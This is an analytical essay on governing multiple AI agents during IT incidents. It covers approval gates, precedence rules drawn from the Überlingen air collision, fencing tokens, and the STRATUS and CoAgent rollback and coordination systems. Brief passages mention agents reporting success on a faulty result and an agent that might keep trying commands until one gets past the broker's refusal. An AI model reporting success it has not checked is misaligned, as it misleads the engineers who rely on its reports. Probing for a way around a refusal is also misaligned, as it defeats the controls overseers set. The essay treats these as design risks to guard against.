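Beth Adele Long would not give AI agents write access. In a question-and-answer session that Salter wrote up, she rejects an exception even for trivial cases, because any write access powerful enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. She adds that a bad AI prediction hurts responders' performance much more than a good one helps it. Junghun Kim of Krafton also restricts AI to assistance, but for a narrower reason. In a conference talk reported by TechTarget, he said that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that the risk is too high when it then takes a critical action that is hard to roll back. This is a good argument against letting an agent wipe a host, but it hardly applies to locking an account, which is easy to undo.

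Roy Illsley, an analyst at Omdia, expects companies to eventually want humans out of the loop because people are "actually slowing down everything". But he is talking about very large data centres, and an online shop has less reason to hurry.

Security practitioners disagree about how much to automate. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe. One analyst considered automated actions too risky. Another thought acting late was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Security chiefs called automation essential given the number of alerts, and one had already automated part of the response to logins from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Only a minority of interviewees would trust a language model to decide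 on its own. These are opinions, and because the interviews began in January 2025, some concern models that are now well out of date.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the argument is about a particular action. Suppose approval takes *w* minutes and each minute of the incident costs *c*. The agent's proposal is wrong with probability *p*, the approver catches a share *q* of the wrong ones, and a wrong action costs *L*. The gate then costs about *cw* and saves about *qpL*, so it is worth having when

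*qpL* > *cw*.

For the account lock, *L* is one employee's inconvenience, while each minute of waiting gives a possible intruder more time. The second analyst is right about that action. For isolating the checkout host, *L* is every sale lost until someone reconnects it, and the chance of error may be high. A manager in the study described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. If the model had been allowed to isolate hosts, it might have interrupted the backups every night.

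A majority of the practitioners also wanted language models to err towards false alarms. That makes sense when a person checks each alarm, but an agent tuned this way and allowed to act on its alarms would keep isolating healthy machines. An organization therefore probably can't combine such a cautious detector with automatic isolation.

### More autonomy or less in the worst incidents

Microsoft's guidance conflicts on which mode an agent should use during an outage. *Incident Response Plans* recommends Autonomous mode for P1 outages, the most severe, and Review mode for less severe alerts. *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, which would include most P1 outages. By default, a new agent starts in Review, but a new response plan starts in Autonomous, even though Microsoft advises customers to begin with Review.

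PagerDuty's advice is clearer than Microsoft's and favors the opposite approach. In *Automate or Elevate?*, Jackson (2025) would let AI handle, for example, database connection errors that affect fewer than 5% of users during business hours. Jackson would send anything that touches payments or security to people immediately, and have people oversee high-stakes cases even where an AI could in theory cope. Neither company offers data for its position, and each position suits what the company sells. Microsoft sells an agent that acts, while PagerDuty sells a service that calls people. If agents act alone only in business hours, as in Jackson's example, they give the least help at 02:00, when people are slowest to respond.

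The case for more autonomy is that a severe outage costs more per minute. But a mistake during a severe outage usually costs more too. If the main effect of a wrong action is to prolong the outage by *m* minutes, then *L* = *cm*, and *c* drops out of the comparison:

*qpm* > *w*.

If an agent has a 10% chance of error, the approver catches half the mistakes and approval takes six minutes, requiring approval saves time on average when a wrong action would add more than two hours to the incident. This threshold is the same whether the shop loses £50 or £5,000 a minute. Severe incidents are more likely to be unfamiliar, which raises the chance of error, *p*, and strengthens the case for approval. The exception is harm that grows by itself while everyone waits, such as an intruder copying data.

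On these figures, whether the rollback needs a gate depends on the release. If the release changed the database, a wrong rollback might take hours to repair, so a six-minute delay is worthwhile. If it didn't, engineers can redeploy it in ten minutes, and the gate loses more time than it saves. The shop could let the repair agent roll back releases that didn't change the database with notice, but it keeps the gate for now because its values for *p* and *q* are guesses.

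Microsoft suggests watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching whatever the team always approves to Autonomous. A small team may see only a handful of incidents in that time. Even after 20 correct proposals in a row, the error rate could still be almost 14% at 95% confidence. The team may also be approving proposals out of habit as fatigue sets in, so it should count how many of the changes worked. Zhao and colleagues want a promoted agent to return to read-only observation if unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data it relies on changes.

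The shop therefore keeps the same permission table at every severity and uses severity to decide how many people to wake. In the checkout case, the fixed program calls the on-call engineer and the security duty officer at the same time, which shortens *w* for both their gates. The containment agent locks the account without waiting for either.

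## How the agents' actions conflict, and which aim prevails

Two actions that are acceptable separately can still conflict. The shop judged each action on its own, and locking the staff account seemed harmless because a mistake would only inconvenience one employee until morning. But if the release pipeline signs in with that employee's account, the lock also stops the repair agent from rolling back the release.

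There are four kinds of conflict, and giving each agent its own area to change reliably prevents only one of them:

| Conflict | Example at the checkout | Do separate areas prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents change the same thing | Two copies of the repair agent roll the checkout back to different releases | Yes, if only one running copy holds the role |
| An agent acts on information that another has made obsolete | The reporting agent drafts "customers can pay again" from a test payment made just before the containment agent isolated the host | No |
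| Separate changes interact through the system | The account lock disables the release pipeline | No |
| Two agents pursue incompatible aims | Repair calls for restarting the host, while containment calls for preserving its memory | No, they only settle who is able to act |

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A single incident can combine several of these problems. In the Amazon Web Services outage, which involved conventional automation rather than AI agents, a program overwrote newer work because it relied on an out-of-date check.

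The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The addresses change constantly as Amazon adds and removes load balancers, the machines that spread traffic across servers. A program called the DNS Planner therefore keeps writing new plans, and three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply them. The copies run independently in separate zones so one can keep working if another fails.

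AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It was, so the Enactor began updating DynamoDB's DNS records one by one.
2. Unusually long delays forced it to retry several updates. It did not repeat the check.
3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these to every record, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
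4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached the record for DynamoDB's main regional address and put its old plan in place of the newer one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every network address from the record.

Deleting the active plan also prevented any Enactor from applying another one, so people had to repair the system by hand. The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the effects on other services lasted well into the afternoon.

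The two Enactors ran the same program and had the same aim. Amazon had protected each individual update, so two Enactors writing at once could not leave a record half changed. An Enactor could still write an old plan in full, because there was a delay between comparing the plans and making the change. If the system had compared the plans again as part of each write, it would have rejected the old plan.

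AI agents are more exposed to this problem because they may spend minutes reasoning between reading something and changing it, while a database transaction typically lasts milliseconds. Long delays, which were exceptional for the Enactor, are therefore normal for a repair agent.

### Sound actions that combine badly

Later that morning, Amazon's load balancers began to fail for a different reason. An automatic system regularly checks the servers behind them and takes unhealthy ones out of service. After the database outage, new servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them. Although the servers were fine, their health checks failed and then passed again, so the system kept removing them and putting them back.

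This extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors.

Removing a broken machine and adding servers after an outage are both sensible. No program overwrote another's settings here, so a lock on any one machine would not have helped. AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, much as the shop limits its containment agent to three account locks an hour.

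The shop can find some of these interactions in advance by checking, for each pair of actions, whether one changes anything the other needs. Eight actions make 28 pairs, which a team can discuss in an afternoon. The team would find that the account lock can block the rollback, and the shop could then give the pipeline its own account.

Checking pairs of actions won't reveal longer chains of effects. In Amazon's incident, an empty DNS record led to failed server launches, then a backlog of network settings, and then misleading health checks. Few teams would have written down that sequence beforehand. The commander therefore also needs a way to turn off each automatic response during the incident, as Amazon's engineers did.

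### Two successful agents and a faulty result

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious failure between two AI agents working on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs applications from packaged copies called images. A faulty rollout had put the wrong image on three services, and Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of the three, the "geo" service. A canary is a trial deployment that later receives a small share of real traffic.

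Agent A listed the deployments and found the three faulty ones. Agent B then looked up geo's current image, which was still the faulty one, and created the canary from it. Agent A repaired its three services. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image and would have raised no alarm until the next release sent customers to it.

The agents never changed the same deployment, since Agent A changed only existing ones and Agent B only created a new one, the canary. The order of events caused the fault. If Agent A had finished first, Agent B would have copied the repaired image. If Agent B had finished first, Agent A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the others.

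Lyu and colleagues conclude that the timing was at fault and that a stronger model would not have acted differently. I think that is slightly too strong, because Agent A's final check listed the canary and the agent dismissed it as outside the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image, or at least mentioned the canary to somebody, though a plan should not depend on an agent noticing.

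In tests by Lyu and colleagues, agents working without coordination reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. The ten workloads were chosen because they produce conflicts, so it is hard to say how often agents' actions conflict in ordinary operations.

Separate roles therefore do not prevent conflict by themselves. The shop's role table gives each agent different things to change, but the agents still rely on facts that others can alter. For example, the diagnosis agent needs to know which release is running, and the repair agent can change that at any moment. The shop adds a column to the table for the facts each role relies on and who can change them. It can then have each agent notified of changes that affect its work, which is roughly how the CoAgent system handles the canary.

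### Überlingen, 2002

Agents with different aims can conflict even when they agree on every fact. In the checkout incident, the repair agent might try to restart the host, which could bring sales back within minutes. The containment agent might try to keep it running, because a restart would erase the host's memory, which may contain an intruder's running programs and passwords that exist nowhere else. Somebody has to decide which aim comes first, and a precedence rule sets out that decision before an incident happens.

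Aviation shows what can happen without a clear rule for which aim prevails. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units give complementary orders, called resolution advisories, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

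The official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller notices the danger late and starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is already starting down |
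| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, saw the Tupolev descending, assumed he had dealt with the danger, and turned to another aircraft.

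The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source, the aircraft would probably have stayed apart. Under TCAS's instructions, one would have climbed while the other descended. Under the controller's, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and, judging by the altitude of the collision, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

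The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to apply. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and listed the response to a "climb" order as a recommendation, but another page prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. European guidance from 1998 put TCAS first, but it had no legal force for either aircraft. BFU described the rules as "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory" and counted them among the systemic causes, along with staffing that left the controller covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested.

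### The rule that followed

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller had ordered. Under the *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, pilots must now follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

TCAS ranks above the controller because it has faster and more accurate data than the controller's radar, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. At Überlingen, the controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after TCAS had ordered it.

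The ranking applies only to a particular kind of danger. According to *ACAS Bulletin 22*, pilots must obey the controller until they receive a resolution advisory, even if they have been warned of nearby traffic. ICAO also gives some warnings precedence over TCAS, including stall and ground-proximity warnings.

UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires the crew to follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and to tell the controller as soon as it can. The controller must then not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. During the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. Afterwards, the crew must promptly return to following the controller's instructions.

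The rule works when people follow it. EUROCONTROL (2007) describes an encounter in which controllers' instructions again contradicted TCAS. Both crews followed TCAS and told the controller, who did not intervene, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. In another encounter, reported by Learmount, a Boeing 767 pilot ignored a TCAS order to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed. The other aircraft was also climbing, as TCAS had ordered, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

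Contradictory documents have also been hard to eliminate. More than a decade after Überlingen, EASA, the European aviation regulator, warned in *SIB 2013-11R1* that crews could still read some manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they saw out of the window.

The shop's broker can block a restart, an advantage over aviation, where a pilot can always move the controls the wrong way. But the broker can't make the agent take the right action instead, so the plan still has to specify what happens after a block.

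### A precedence rule for the checkout

The shop's rule for a host under suspicion has four parts:

1. Rule: while a security alert on a host is open, preserving its memory takes precedence over restarting it. Nobody restarts the host until the containment agent has saved a copy of the memory and the broker has verified it.
2. Exception: the commander, with the security duty officer's consent, may have a person restart the host sooner if waiting would cause greater harm that they cannot prevent by isolating the host or using another server.
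3. Tie-break: if these two disagree, or one of them does not answer within five minutes, the host keeps running.
4. End: the rule stops applying when the broker has verified the copy or the security duty officer closes the alert.

The tie-break favours the choice that leaves the other one open. The shop can restart the host an hour later, but it can't recover memory that a restart has erased. If the copy fails and the two people still disagree, the tie-break could leave the host running indefinitely, so the dispute goes to someone senior to both.

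The rule also has to fit the shop's existing permissions, which forbid agents to destroy evidence that nobody can recreate. A restart destroys such evidence if no copy exists yet. The shop therefore enters restarts in its permission table as two separate actions. Agents may not restart the host before the broker has verified the copy, and they need the commander's approval to restart it after that.

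Customers do not have to wait for the copy, because the repair agent can immediately start a second checkout server from the last release that worked. It must not duplicate the existing host, or the new server will have the faulty release, just as the canary had the faulty image, and possibly whatever the intruder left behind. If the second server works, restarting the first one is no longer urgent, and the two aims hardly conflict.

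The rule should prohibit any action that erases the host's memory, not only a restart, because shutting the host down erases it too. An agent that receives only an error message might try one command after another until something works, so the broker's refusal should include the reason and when the rule is likely to end. The commander gets the same message.

The agents' instructions can contradict each other, as passages in the Tupolev's manual did. If the shop tells the repair agent to restore service as fast as possible and the containment agent to preserve all evidence, neither instruction covers what to do when the two conflict. The shop should rank these aims only in the broker's policy and have both agents' instructions refer to it.

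Another business might reasonably put the restart first. A small shop with nobody to analyse a copy of the memory, for example, gains little by saving one. But whichever ranking a business chooses, its agents and its people must all use it.

### Fixed precedence or negotiation

A precedence rule gives one side everything it asks for, even when a compromise would serve both better. Agents could negotiate instead. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested negotiation on a simulated power grid with two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar plants.

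Two agents using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed about how to run the equipment in one hour. The cost agent aimed to avoid buying expensive electricity, so it proposed running the generators and discharging the batteries. The resilience agent aimed to keep reserves for an emergency, so it proposed saving the diesel and charging the batteries.

The study compared three ways of settling the dispute, with 20 trials of each. In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged offers with each other. In mediation, a third agent collected their offers and proposed compromises. In the procedural version, a fixed program did the mediator's job by calculating a weighted average of the offers:

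*c*ₖ = Σ *w*ᵢₖ*x*ᵢₖ / Σ *w*ᵢₖ, where *w*ᵢₖ = *d*(*x*ᵢ₀, *c*ₖ₋₁) / *d*(*x*ᵢₖ, *c*ₖ₋₁).

Here *x*ᵢₖ is agent *i*'s offer in round *k*, *c*ₖ is the compromise and *d* is the distance between two sets of power levels. Every agent starts with a weight of 1 and gains weight by moving its offer closer to the last compromise. For example, an agent whose first offer was 10 units from that compromise and whose current offer is 5 units from it has a weight of 2.

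A score of 1 means that an agent got the best possible result for its aim, and 0 means the worst:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Program with weighted average | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat splitting the difference. Direct negotiation had the best combined result, but its outcomes varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues report that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer, but less efficient. They base the fairness claim on how evenly the agents shared the losses in individual trials. The average scores don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the agents was 0.07 with both direct negotiation and the program, and 0.12 with the mediator.

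The program still looks for a compromise, so it is not a precedence rule. The study did not test fixed precedence, but its likely score follows from the other figures. The midpoint gives each agent 0.5, and each score changes in proportion to the power levels, so giving one agent everything would score 1 for that agent and 0 for the other. The total of 1 is less than the 1.27 from direct negotiation. If the two aims matter equally, negotiation is clearly better in this case.

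I would not apply that result to the checkout host. The agents could agree on a little less diesel and a little more battery because power output is divisible, but a host's memory is either kept or lost. The useful compromise is to copy the memory first, restart the host later and serve customers from another machine in the meantime. People can work that out before the incident, when they have time.

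Negotiation also takes time and can fail. In the one trial for which the study gives details, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The program reached its limit of ten rounds without agreement because the resilience agent would not accept discharging the batteries, so the last weighted average became the result. Yet the cost agent's printed instructions included a warning that without agreement in ten rounds it would "not be considered in the future". The study does not report how long a round takes. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the first TCAS order, and spent some of them discussing whom to obey.

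An intruder could also exploit negotiation between the agents. If the repair agent can persuade the containment agent not to preserve evidence, an intruder might be able to do the same by planting a false message in a log.

Negotiation suits cases where agents can divide a resource and a poor split would do little harm. Suppose the diagnosis and containment agents both need to search a database that is already slow. The commander can set a safe limit on the total number of queries and let the agents divide it between them. If they have not agreed after three rounds, each gets half.

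## Ordering and undoing changes to shared systems

A precedence rule decides which aim takes priority, but it doesn't control when a change arrives. An agent with permission, approval and the right aim can still send its command a minute after another responder has repaired the checkout in a different way. The shop needs a way to refuse late changes and reverse bad ones.

### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

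A lock lets only one responder change a resource at a time. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that keep a system correct. If a lock fails between two diagnosis agents, they may just run the same search twice, but a lock that fails during a rollback may leave the shop's checkout on the wrong release. Kleppmann considers a simple lock on one server good enough for saving effort, but argues that correctness needs a much stricter mechanism.

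An agent that crashes while holding a lock would block the other agents permanently. Most systems therefore use a lease, which expires unless its holder renews it. But an agent that pauses may not notice when it resumes that its lease has expired.

Suppose the shop's broker grants 60-second leases on the setting that determines which release the checkout runs. Release 8.3 is the faulty one.

| Time | Event | Token |
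| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:14:00 | Copy A of the repair agent obtains the lease | 33 |
| 02:14:20 | The engineer approves a rollback to 8.2, but A's model stalls before sending the command | 33 |
| 02:15:00 | A's lease expires | – |
| 02:15:05 | The coordinator starts copy B, which obtains the lease | 34 |
| 02:15:40 | B finds the same fault in 8.2, and the engineer approves 8.1 instead | 34 |
| 02:15:50 | B rolls back to 8.1, and customers can pay again | 34 |
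| 02:16:30 | A resumes and sends its command to roll back to 8.2 | 33 |

Without the tokens in the last column, A's command succeeds and the checkout fails again. The approval gate doesn't prevent this, because the engineer approved that command two minutes earlier.

A fencing token works like the term number on the commander's orders. It rises every time someone obtains the lease, and every command has to carry it. A's command arrives with token 33 after the broker has already granted 34, so the broker refuses it (the numbers come from Kleppmann's example). A must then read the state of the checkout again and ask for a new lease.

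Checking the clock just before sending the command would not have helped A, because the pause can fall between the check and the command. The network can also delay a command. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

Whatever checks a token must compare it with the latest one granted. A resource that records only the highest token it has received would have accepted A's command at 02:15:20, because B had not sent anything yet. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, where a server can check a token against either the service's own records or the most recent token the server has received. The shop's broker grants the leases itself, so it refuses token 33 from the moment it grants 34.

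For systems that can't check tokens, Chubby has a fallback that Burrows calls imperfect. If a lock holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby prevents anyone else from taking the lock for a set time of up to one minute. This covers most delayed messages between ordinary programs, but a language model can easily spend longer than a minute on one step. The shop's broker instead checks tokens for systems that can't, which leaves only the risk of a delay between the broker and the system.

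A valid token shows that an agent still holds the lease, but the agent's information may be out of date. Chubby also keeps a number that rises whenever a file's contents change, and a program can make its write conditional on that number. Similarly, the shop allows a rollback only if the checkout still runs the release that the agent diagnosed.

Not every lock product issues tokens. Redlock, a method of keeping a lock on several database servers, issues none and depends on reasonably accurate timing. Kleppmann's article is mainly a criticism of Redlock. Redlock's designer, antirez (2016), published a rebuttal the next day, and Kleppmann granted some of his points but kept his conclusion. Hazelcast documents a lock that does issue tokens. A team can reproduce the expired lease and the fix with two small programs from etcd, an open-source data store.

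### STRATUS: one writer, a checkpoint and an undo

A command can also arrive on time, from the right agent, and make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, deal with that problem in a system that repairs cloud services without a human. It has four agents:

| Agent | Job | Can it change the system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Notices the failure and establishes the starting state | No |
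| Diagnosis | Looks for the faulty component and the cause | No |
| Mitigation | Plans a repair and carries it out | Yes |
| Undo | Reverses a failed repair | Yes |

A fixed program decides which agent runs next. A lock ensures that the mitigation and undo agents never make changes at the same time.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score for the state *s* of the whole system:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|.

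Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| is the number of violated service-level agreements (promises to users about speed or availability), and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy machines, a measure of lost capacity. The positive weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ reflect how much each kind of problem matters. If the entire system is down, severity is infinite.

Each attempt at a repair follows four steps:

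1. Record the current state as a checkpoint.
2. Run at most *K* = 20 commands.
3. Measure severity again, and keep the changes if it is no higher than at the checkpoint.
4. Otherwise restore the checkpoint, and try a different plan.

Chen and colleagues chose 20 after varying the total number of steps an agent could take on a problem. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from zero at three steps to about 54% at ten, and hardly improved after 15.

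In one of their examples, the agent moves work off a machine and rebalances it, and severity goes from 12 to 18 to 9. They don't give the counts behind these numbers, but with weights of 1, 3 and 3, three alerts, two broken promises and one unhealthy machine would give 3 + 6 + 3 = 12. The move would then temporarily break two more promises, raising severity to 3 + 12 + 3 = 18. Once the faulty machine was out of service and the extra disruption had passed, severity would be 3 + 6 + 0 = 9. The changes stay because 9 is less than 12, whereas a rule that judged each command separately would have stopped the repair at 18.

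In the other example, the agent stops a service, installs a bad version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because severity ends higher than it started, the undo agent restores the checkpoint, and the other agents see a severity of 15 both before and after the attempt.

The argument that severity never visibly exceeds its starting value is an induction. Let *b* be the severity when the detection agent finds the failure. The claim clearly holds at that moment. Suppose it holds at some later point, so that severity is at most *b*. Three things can happen next:

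- An agent reads something. The state doesn't change, so severity is still at most *b*.
- A repair ends and the changes stay. The rule allows this only if severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, where it was at most *b*.
- A repair ends and the undo agent restores the checkpoint, where severity was at most *b*.

The claim therefore holds after every step. It doesn't guarantee improvement, because a repair that leaves severity unchanged also passes the test.

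### Where the guarantee stops

The third case in the induction needs a perfect undo. STRATUS records the earlier state of each object that the mitigation agent changes and restores these states in reverse order. If an agent changes a database address from A to B and then from B to C, the undo has to restore B before A, or the address ends up at B. STRATUS either rejects commands that have no undo action or makes them reversible. For example, it changes a command to delete a file into one that moves the file to a backup volume.

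This works well for Kubernetes settings because Kubernetes stores a description of how the system should be set up and keeps adjusting the system to match. Restoring the old description usually brings back the old setup, but it can't recover what a program held in memory or an order that a customer abandoned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing every change remains a practical challenge.

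Suppose each undo leaves a small problem that adds 2 points to severity. After the bad installation above is undone, severity is 17 instead of 15. The next attempt uses 17 as its checkpoint, so the rule now accepts any result up to 17. After nine failed attempts, severity is 15 + 9 × 2 = 33, which is worse than the 30 that the rule originally rejected. The shop's program therefore also measures severity after every undo. If it is higher than at the checkpoint, the agent loses its write authority and the commander decides what to do.

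Even a perfect undo hides the bad period from the other agents but not from customers, who experience severity 24 and then 30 until the undo finishes. A limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long that takes, so at the checkout the shop adds a limit of five minutes per attempt.

The induction also assumes that only the agents change the system. In a real incident, the fault may spread during a good repair, and the rule then reverses the repair. Late at night, a useless or harmful change can pass the test because traffic falls and alerts clear by themselves.

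The score leaves out security, which is probably its most serious limit for the checkout. Cutting the host off from the network adds lost capacity and broken promises to the score, so the rule would undo the containment and reconnect the intruder. Opening a database to the public internet might clear several alerts and pass the severity test. The shop applies that test only to repairs, and the security duty officer judges containment.

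### Benchmark results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the best other agent. In ITBench, it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. But in AIOpsLab it took an average of 812 seconds per problem, while the runner-up took 223. STRATUS also cost about four times as much.

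The models are old. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 all date from 2024, and with the last two STRATUS solved only 23.1% of the AIOpsLab problems. Current models should do better, so the comparison between versions of the system is more useful than the success rates themselves:

| Version (GPT-4o) | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50% |
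| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

In AIOpsLab, retrying from the state a failed repair left behind solved just one more problem than not retrying, while retrying from a clean state solved seven more. This is consistent with STRATUS often needing several guesses. It retried at least once in over 80% of the problems, and five times or more in over 30%.

Undo made no difference to the success rate in ITBench, because eight of the failures there disappeared when the agent restarted the affected components. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix persistent real faults, such as a wrong setting. The evidence for undo is therefore limited to six of 13 problems in one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also compared several values of the model's randomness setting on the same 13 problems. The best result was 69.2%, and the other values gave between 33.3% and 56.4%.

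One test case shows why an agent should not rely on a single signal to decide that it has finished. After a first repair, every component appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests still failed because the service was running the wrong program. STRATUS checks alerts, test requests and component health together, so it kept working and found the fault. At the shop, a repair counts as finished only when a test payment has gone through.

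### Why database methods suit agents badly

STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, so a containment agent might have to wait for another agent to finish a 20-command repair. Databases have for decades let many users make changes at once, mostly in one of two ways. With locking, a transaction locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. With validation, a transaction runs without locks, and the database checks at the end whether another transaction has changed the data it read. If so, the database discards the transaction's work and runs it again.

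Both methods assume that the work is short. Agents reason for so long between steps that a lock can block other agents for minutes, and a restart throws away minutes of paid reasoning.

Agents also read far more than they need. Lyu and colleagues describe agents that search a whole repository or list everything in a cluster before they begin. Under locking, two such agents soon deadlock because each has locked something for reading that the other needs to change. Neither can continue until the system makes one give up. Under validation, almost any change by one agent touches something the other has read, so agents routinely have to restart.

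A restarted agent may not repeat its earlier work. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) note in *Tracking State Footprints* that a new run produces different reasoning, and nothing records what the previous run had decided but not yet written down.

Giving each agent its own copy of the system works for software code. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents with separate copies solved 63.3% of their tasks, while agents sharing one copy solved 55.5% and a single agent solved 57.2%. But the shop has only one live checkout. It can't let an agent repair a copy for ten minutes and then merge the result, because customers will have placed orders in the meantime.

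### CoAgent: a fixed order and notices

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on the idea that an agent, unlike a database transaction, can understand a conflict and repair its own plan. Software between the agents and their tools gives every agent a rank at launch. The agents work at the same time, but the final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in order of rank.

Four rules produce this result:

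1. When an agent reads something, it sees the changes of agents ranked before it and none from agents ranked after it. CoAgent uses saved copies or recorded results where it can, and otherwise temporarily undoes the later agents' changes.
2. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later one a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected part of its work.
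3. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent's change arrives late, CoAgent mechanically undoes the later-ranked changes to the same thing and restores the right order. It skips this when a later change would simply overwrite the earlier one anyway.
4. An action that nobody can undo waits until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

Agents are notified only of changes made by agents earlier in the order, because notices in both directions could make them correct their values forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If each were notified of the other's changes, the first would set *x* to 4, the second would set *y* to 2, the first would correct *x* to 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and ignores later changes to *y*. The second then sets *y* to 2, and both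 are done.

The undo actions have to exist before a conflict occurs. Every tool that makes changes has a preparation step that saves whatever its undo will need. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the tables and their contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards.

In the canary case, the agent creating the trial deployment received a notice as soon as the other agent repaired the original image. It changed one field and kept the rest of its work. It finished the correction 6.4 seconds after the repair, while the validation method needed about 29 seconds to discard the work and redo it.

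| Method in the canary case | Time | Correct result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Validation and restart | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes |

### Ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues compared the same five methods on ten pairs of tasks, five from office work and five from cloud repair. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model. Speed and token use below are relative to running the agents one after the other.

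| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One after the other | Reference | 1.0× | 1.0× | – |
| No coordination | 13% of trials | About 1.5× | About 1.0× | Agents acted on outdated information |
| Locking | Far more than without coordination | 1.04× | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Validation and restart | Far more than without coordination | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
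| CoAgent | About 5% below the reference | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials |

CoAgent was about 1.4× as fast as running the agents in sequence, close to the 1.5× or so that uncoordinated agents reached. At that speed, two tasks that take ten minutes in total when run in sequence take about seven. Locking and validation offered little benefit here, because running the agents in sequence was simpler and about as fast.

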